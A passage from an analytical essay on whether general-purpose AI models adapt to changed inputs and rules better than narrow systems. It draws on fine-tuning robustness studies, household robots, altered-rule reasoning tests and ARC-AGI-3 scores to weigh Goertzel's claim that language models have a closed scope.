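where the part in brackets is the feature and $v$ is the head. Broad training has given $b_1 = b_2 = 0.5$, which is an excellent feature, because multiplying it by 2 gives the right answer for every input. But in the new task's training data, $x_2$ happens to be 0 in every example.

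- Linear probing keeps $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed and finds $v = 2$. The model now computes $x_1 + x_2$, which is right even for inputs unlike the new training data.
- Fine-tuning starts from some arbitrary head, say $v = 0.5$, and changes everything at once. Each change to $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 0.5. $v$ and $b_1$ start equal and affect the error equally, so they rise together until both are 1. The model now computes $x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

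Both models fit the new training data perfectly. On an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the first correctly outputs 2 and the second outputs 1.5. Fine-tuning adjusted the second model's feature only in the direction that the data covered, and the head now fits the adjusted part but not the rest.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with two linear layers, assuming that the original features are good and that the shifted inputs differ in directions absent from the new training data. They also checked the prediction in real, nonlinear networks and found that fine-tuning changed the features of familiar pictures more than those of shifted ones. Their remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, the head would already be 2 and the error 0, so fine-tuning would change nothing. In the experiments, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning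 by about 1 point in familiar conditions and 10 points after the shift.

Even ordinary fine-tuning does not always cause this loss. When the shift was very small or the original features were poor, fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the shifted data as well.

Wortsman and colleagues found a remedy that can be applied after fine-tuning, with no further training. If $\theta_0$ are the parameters of the general model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one, they build a third model with parameters

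$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The table gives the accuracy of each model in per cent.

| Test set | General CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Averaged, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
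| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an earlier model mislabelled) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The specialised model beat general CLIP by 6 points on ImageNetV2, a test set meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test. It lost on the other four shifted sets, whose pictures differ more from ImageNet's. So specialising worked better for the smallest of these changes, which is the kind Goertzel's claim is about.

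Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks normally gives a model no better than guessing, because the same parameter can play a different role in each. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the general model and apparently doesn't move its parameters far enough to change their roles. The two models also make different mistakes. In a simpler experiment that fine-tuned only the last layer, the general model tended to be more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned one on ordinary pictures, so the more reliable model usually had more influence on the combined answer.

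An engineer who looks only at ordinary accuracy may not notice that fine-tuning has made a model less robust. Wortsman and colleagues compared fine-tuned models that differed only in the size of their training steps. Their accuracy on ImageNet differed by 0.3 points, but their accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. As with the ResNet-50 copies that differed only in their random seed, an engineer could not tell from the familiar test which model would cope better with changed inputs.

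The same averaging also helps language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model is fine-tuned on reasoning problems, early versions produce more varied solutions, while later versions are more often right on the first attempt. Averaging their parameters keeps much of both advantages. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher rate of correct first attempts with less data. However, these tests concern variety in a model's answers, not changed inputs.

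### Robots in homes they have never seen

For a household robot, every new home is a change of context. The robot model π0.5 did badly on some of the altered LIBERO tasks, but the company Physical Intelligence had designed it mainly to work in unfamiliar homes. *π0.5* (2025) describes tests with wheeled robots with two arms and four cameras. A person gives a command such as "place the dishes in the sink". The model chooses the next step, for instance picking up a cup, and then controls the robot's movements.

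The developers tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, and these tasks often took 2 to 5 minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, and the developers report consistent success in each home. They also used mock kitchens and bedrooms for controlled comparisons.

One of these comparisons varied the number of training homes and other locations from 3 to 104. More locations normally also mean more data, which could by itself explain an improvement. Every model therefore trained for 40,000 steps on the same number of different examples. Average performance on four household tasks in the unseen mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

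In this experiment, enough variety was about as useful to the robot as having seen the home, although a narrow robot that knows one home thoroughly might be expected to do best there. Chen and colleagues' earlier experiment with varied layouts for a real robot arm had suggested the same.

The variety of homes wasn't sufficient on its own. The 104-location model had also learned from other kinds of robots, and a model trained only on the mobile robots' data from those locations did significantly worse. A model trained only on data from the test homes also did significantly worse, which is more surprising because it had seen the rooms in which it was tested. It may have had too few examples of how to grasp and place things, which data from robots in other places could supply.

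Different training data helped with different kinds of novelty. Leaving out web images and text made no significant difference to household tasks in the mock homes, but it made the robot clearly worse at picking up a named object from a category missing from its robot data. The web data had presumably shown the model what such objects look like. As the number of training locations grew, the robot improved faster with new objects from familiar categories than with objects from unfamiliar ones.

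*π0.5* also lists remaining failures with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that are physically hard to open, and spills hidden by the robot's arm. The model's later results on LIBERO show that a model that succeeds in new homes can still fail after a small change. Models tested on LIBERO are normally fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks first, which may have made π0.5 less robust in the way Kumar and colleagues describe. Checking this would require testing the same model on the same scenes before and after fine-tuning.

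### Generality or coverage?

There are two possible explanations for the advantage of broadly trained models. One is generality, meaning that learning to do many things gives a model knowledge that also applies to conditions unlike any in its training data. The other is coverage, meaning that a broad training set is more likely to include the new conditions or something close to them. If coverage is the whole explanation, a narrow system trained on equally varied inputs should be just as robust.

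The experiments on CLIP come close to testing this, because they varied the training task and the training images separately.

| | ImageNet photographs | Broader collection from Flickr or the web |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for ImageNet's categories | ordinary robustness | about as robust as CLIP |
| Model that matches pictures with captions | ordinary robustness | robust |

Changing the pictures had a large effect, and changing the task had almost none. The classifier in the top right cell could do only one task, yet it coped with shifts about as well as a model that accepts any category a user can name. This favours coverage as the explanation, but the evidence isn't perfect because the classifier began with general training on unlabelled pictures, so its features were not tied to ImageNet's categories.

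Training data can cover a situation without containing that exact situation. The robots had never seen the test homes, but a new kitchen probably combines features that are each present in some training kitchen. More photographs would not cover the ways sketches differ from them, and CLIP lost most of its advantage on sketches once these were removed from its training data. FourCastNet, a very narrow weather model, showed the same pattern with strong cyclones, which it could forecast in a new ocean only if it had seen them in another.

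A cleaner experiment would vary the breadth of the task separately from whether the training data covers one particular change. Researchers could take chest X-rays from ten makes of scanner and train four models of the same design on the same number of images. Two would learn to detect only pneumonia, and two would learn to detect fifty findings, including pneumonia, from the same images. In each pair, one model would train on images from all ten makes and the other on images from only nine. The researchers would match the models' accuracy at detecting pneumonia on the nine makes they all trained on, then test all four on the tenth.

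If only coverage matters, the two models that had seen the tenth scanner would do equally well, and the two that hadn't would do equally badly. If generality matters too, the fifty-finding model's performance would drop less than the pneumonia model's even when neither had seen that scanner. Both tasks need to use the same images. Otherwise the broader task would bring in more varied images, and the effects of generality and coverage couldn't be separated, as they can't be in most comparisons between a general-purpose model and a specialised one.

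The researchers should then give the two models that hadn't seen the scanner a few labelled images from it at a time, and count how many each needs to regain its former accuracy. This would test the third premise, which is about adapting. CLIP learned renditions faster after training on more photographs, which suggests that breadth may matter more for recovery than for the first score. If a general model initially lost as much accuracy as the narrow one but recovered with a tenth of the examples, that would support the premise better than CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R do.

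## General systems given changed rules and unfamiliar tasks

CLIP had to handle new pictures and the household robots had to handle new rooms, but what people wanted from them stayed the same. The third premise also covers changes in what people want. Language models are convenient for testing this because a user can state a new rule in a sentence.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models 11 familiar tasks with altered rules. The new rules changed the answers but not the general method. The simplest case is two-digit addition. To add 35 and 46 in ordinary base 10, you add 5 and 6 to get eleven, write 1, carry 1, and get 81. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and the left-hand column counts nines. Eleven is one nine plus two, so you write 2, carry 1, and get 82. A model that has learned how to add should do both sums about equally well, while one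 that mostly remembers sums will tend to answer 81 even in base 9.

A model could also fail because it misunderstood the new rule. The researchers checked for this with easier questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20). The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task and altered rule | Ordinary rule | Altered rule | Easy check of the altered rule |
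|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| The card game SET, with the rule for numbers inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Output of a Python program, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Logic, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 usually answered questions about the new rule correctly but often failed to apply it. In the chess task, it gave the right starting squares for the knights and bishops every time. But when it judged whether openings from those squares were legal, it scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing, as half of the openings were legal.

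A general-purpose model can also lose much of its competence after a small change. How familiar the altered rule was seemed to matter more than how close it was to the ordinary one. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers often use, but only 38.6% in base 9, which is closer to base 10 than either.

Adding a single worked sum to the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, GPT-4 needed 16 worked sums to reach 88.4%. This was in-context learning, but a person had to supply the examples. Wu and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, so the comparison in the third premise remains untested. They suspect that people could generalise to the new rules if they had enough time, which is plausible for base 9.

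### Altered problems for newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The reasoning models of 2025 still tended to solve the familiar version of a problem when given an altered one. *UniCode* (2025) turned programming problems that models had handled well into 132 new ones. Some models coped with a new story around the same problem, but all did much worse when the structure of the reasoning changed, and they often solved the original problem instead. OpenAI's o4-mini did worst, dropping 37%, when its program had to be fast enough for much larger inputs.

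*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports the same error with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best of the 11 models tested were nearly perfect on the classics, but their accuracy fell sharply on the variants, mostly because they gave the stock solution. In an invented example, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. He needs seven crossings if the boat holds one of them at a time, but only one if it holds all three. A model that recalls the classic puzzle may answer seven in both cases. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

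Models did even worse with images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether models could count the pieces in images of chess and Chinese chess boards with altered starting positions. The reasoning models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right more than 26% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which answered without extended reasoning, were right less than 10% of the time.

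Some of the loss in performance after a rule change may come from the new wording. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), three widely used open models gave different answers to between 28.8% and 45.1% of school mathematics problems after changes that left the task and the correct answer the same, such as a new character name or "5 dollars" in place of "$5". A good test of altered rules should therefore also include problems that are only reworded, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the rules.

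*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that newer models can apply an unfamiliar rule. The researchers wrote 70 small text games by hand and kept most of them off the internet. Players normally have to work out the rules, but in one experiment the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of how each game works and how to win it, with no advice on strategy. The model won 69 games and completed seven of the eight levels in the other. GPT-4's failure to use new rules that it could state seems largely to have gone, at least for short text games. Rerunning the 2023 tasks on current models would test this more directly.

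The games in DiG-bench also have no famous version with a stock answer for the model to fall back on, unlike the altered puzzles, and this may have helped. If this explains the difference in performance, a slightly changed familiar task can be harder for a general-purpose model than an entirely new one. The robot arms that went back to the old object when the instruction changed had the same difficulty. Goertzel's "a little bit" would then describe the most troublesome kind of change for both language models and narrow systems.

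### Games without instructions

A user who writes down the new rule does part of the adapting for the system. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires the player to work out the rules. Chollet co-founded the organisation, and the test applies his idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games shown on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning. The prompt tells AI models only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, so a player can't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go".

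The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the number a typical successful human took, with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third, so a model that finished only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score about 7%.

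The best models at release did far worse than that. The table shows official scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models. The later figures come from the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

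| Model | Time of the result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion if at least two finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The semi-private games are harder for both people and AI, so Astra's 62.7% on them is probably above what the average tester would score. However, OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, and people who finish slowly also lose points under this formula.

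### Astra's two scores

On the day it published the 62.7%, ARC Prize also reported that Astra had scored 99.9% on the same semi-private games. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long history into a summary.

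| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These results support two readings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the software, noting that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. If the adapter helps mainly by keeping hidden reasoning, this gain is puzzling, since there should be little reasoning to keep at zero effort. Perhaps the summaries of earlier play matter more.

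The other interpretation is that the result is mainly due to the model, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. In July, OpenAI had complained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of long histories, so the model had to keep working out the game afresh. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That is still about 60 points below Astra's score with similar software on harder games, so most of this gap must come from the model. OpenAI's announcement of Astra also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who described the model's ability to solve new environments as a "meaningful step change".

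The 99.9% can't be divided into a share for the model and a share for the software, because each made the other more useful. The third premise concerns whether a person had to step in when the game changed. The adapter belongs to the system under the rule that a system includes everything that runs without a human decision after the change. OpenAI uses the same two features in its ordinary products, and nobody adjusted them between games. So the 99.9% seems the better measure of whether the whole system adapts by itself, while the 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. The Decoder reports that the foundation defended its standard setup as a fair basis for such comparisons. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

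A harness can also contain human preparation for a particular test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but in a further game the score was 0.0% with and without it. After Astra's release, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reported a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.2%. The higher figure is self-reported and advertises the toolkit, so it is weaker evidence than the foundation's own tests.

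Battleday and colleagues' basic setup for DiG-bench already let models keep their reasoning between moves, where the provider allowed it. Putting Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro into more elaborate agent software did not improve their results on the 20 or so hardest games. Opus 5 also did no better in Prime Agent, a product that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. This suggests that agent software helps mainly by restoring memory that a test has taken away, and adds little to a model's ability to discover rules.

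The same researchers rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose official score at release was 0.40%, completed every level of all five in about as many steps as people took. The setup removed the grid of colours and also preserved the model's reasoning, so it is unclear which change helped more. Either way, the official scores of spring 2026 understated how well such models could learn new rules.

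Astra also sometimes wrote its own software. ARC Prize tested it in another harness, in which it could run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find a path, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. People had provided the means to run code, but the model wrote the tools for each game.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort also needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

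### Agents trained to adapt

A system can learn a new task within a few attempts even without broad training on text. In 2023, DeepMind presented AdA (Adaptive Agent), which acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Each task has its own goal and its own rules for what happens when objects touch, and the agent may have to discover some of these rules by experiment.

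DeepMind trained AdA by reinforcement learning on a huge range of such tasks, choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at the time. For the test, DeepMind froze the parameters and had the agent try an unfamiliar task several times in a row, with a memory of its earlier attempts. It typically explored at first and then used what it had found. On hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

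AdA is hard to classify. It can do nothing outside its simulated world, so it is narrow by most definitions, yet nobody has to reconfigure it when the rules change inside that world. This makes it a counterexample to the second premise, but with the same limit as KataGo, because its designers chose the kinds of object and rule from which they built every task. The range of possible tasks was so large that the agent could not simply recognise each one and needed a general method for finding out the rules.

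Specialised learners also led the first trial of ARC-AGI-3. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best AI system in the July 2025 preview was StochasticGoose, a reinforcement-learning agent with a convolutional network, which scored 12.58%. More than 1,200 people had played the preview games, most of them successfully. The preview used different games from the full test, so its score can't be compared directly with the 0.50% that Opus 4.6 reached eight months later. But it suggests that broad knowledge gave language models little advantage over a small, purpose-built learner then. By the summer of 2026, when Opus 5 had reached 30%, language models appeared to have an advantage.

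### Is the scope of language models still closed?

Goertzel says language models have a closed scope, the tasks exemplified on the internet, and unpublished games seem to lie outside it. When Battleday and colleagues hid the rules of their 70 games, Opus 5 won 50, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. In one of the published games, the player has to discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. If the closed scope consists of particular tasks, Opus 5's success in such games counts against Goertzel's view, as do Astra's scores on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games.

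He could accept these results if the scope consists of *kinds* of task. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models in so many simulated environments that a new short game often falls between games the model has practised. The Decoder similarly considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, which Anthropic had not explained. If they are right, people widened the scope between releases, but it was still closed each time. The familiarity effect in Wu and colleagues' base arithmetic and the stock answers to altered puzzles also fit this view.

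The earlier ARC puzzles represent colours by numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on them without explaining in the prompt which number stood for which colour, the model still used the right colours in its reasoning. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on plenty of ARC data. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs put together. The differences between the two sets make it harder to prepare for the private games by practising on the public ones, but the foundation can't compare its games with everything that companies use in training.

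In his 2023 paper, Goertzel counts a hybrid system as a language model if the language model does most of the work and coordinates the other parts. Astra in the Provider Adapter easily meets that condition, so he could not dismiss the 99.9% merely because software helped the model.

Defenders of the closed-scope view can explain any success by saying that the training data must have covered something similar, so the view is testable only if someone fixes the scope in advance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for CLIP by removing sketches and paintings from its training pictures. A developer could likewise train a model without any games whose rules the player has to discover, then test it on DiG-bench. If it did nearly as well as a model trained on such games, that would be strong evidence against a closed scope. Failure would suggest that the 2026 scores depended on similar games in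 the training data.

Results in the hardest games don't settle the question. In DiG-bench's top two levels of difficulty, the models in the basic setup together won only 9 of 20 games, although at least one person had won each game on a first attempt. But Battleday and colleagues assigned games to these levels because models found them hard, which partly explains the low scores. Most of the human players enjoy puzzles, and some spent more than an hour on a game. Their wins show that the games can be won, but not that an ordinary person would win more than the 50 games Opus 5 won.

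Goertzel also has a more demanding standard for open-ended intelligence, which is the ability to invent new kinds of tasks. People invented many of the tasks that now appear on the internet, which nobody knew how to do a century ago. ARC-AGI-3 can't test for this ability because its designers decided in advance what counts as winning, and ARC Prize says that Astra's success does not make it an AGI. Mathematics comes closer to testing it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. If so, the solution can't have been in the training data. Goertzel could still reply that proving theorems is a familiar kind of task, even when the theorem is new.

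But most people would also have a closed scope by that standard. Few ever invent a new kind of task, and those who do usually build on the work of many others. A fair comparison would set one model against one person, or a large community of models against a human community, and give both enough time.
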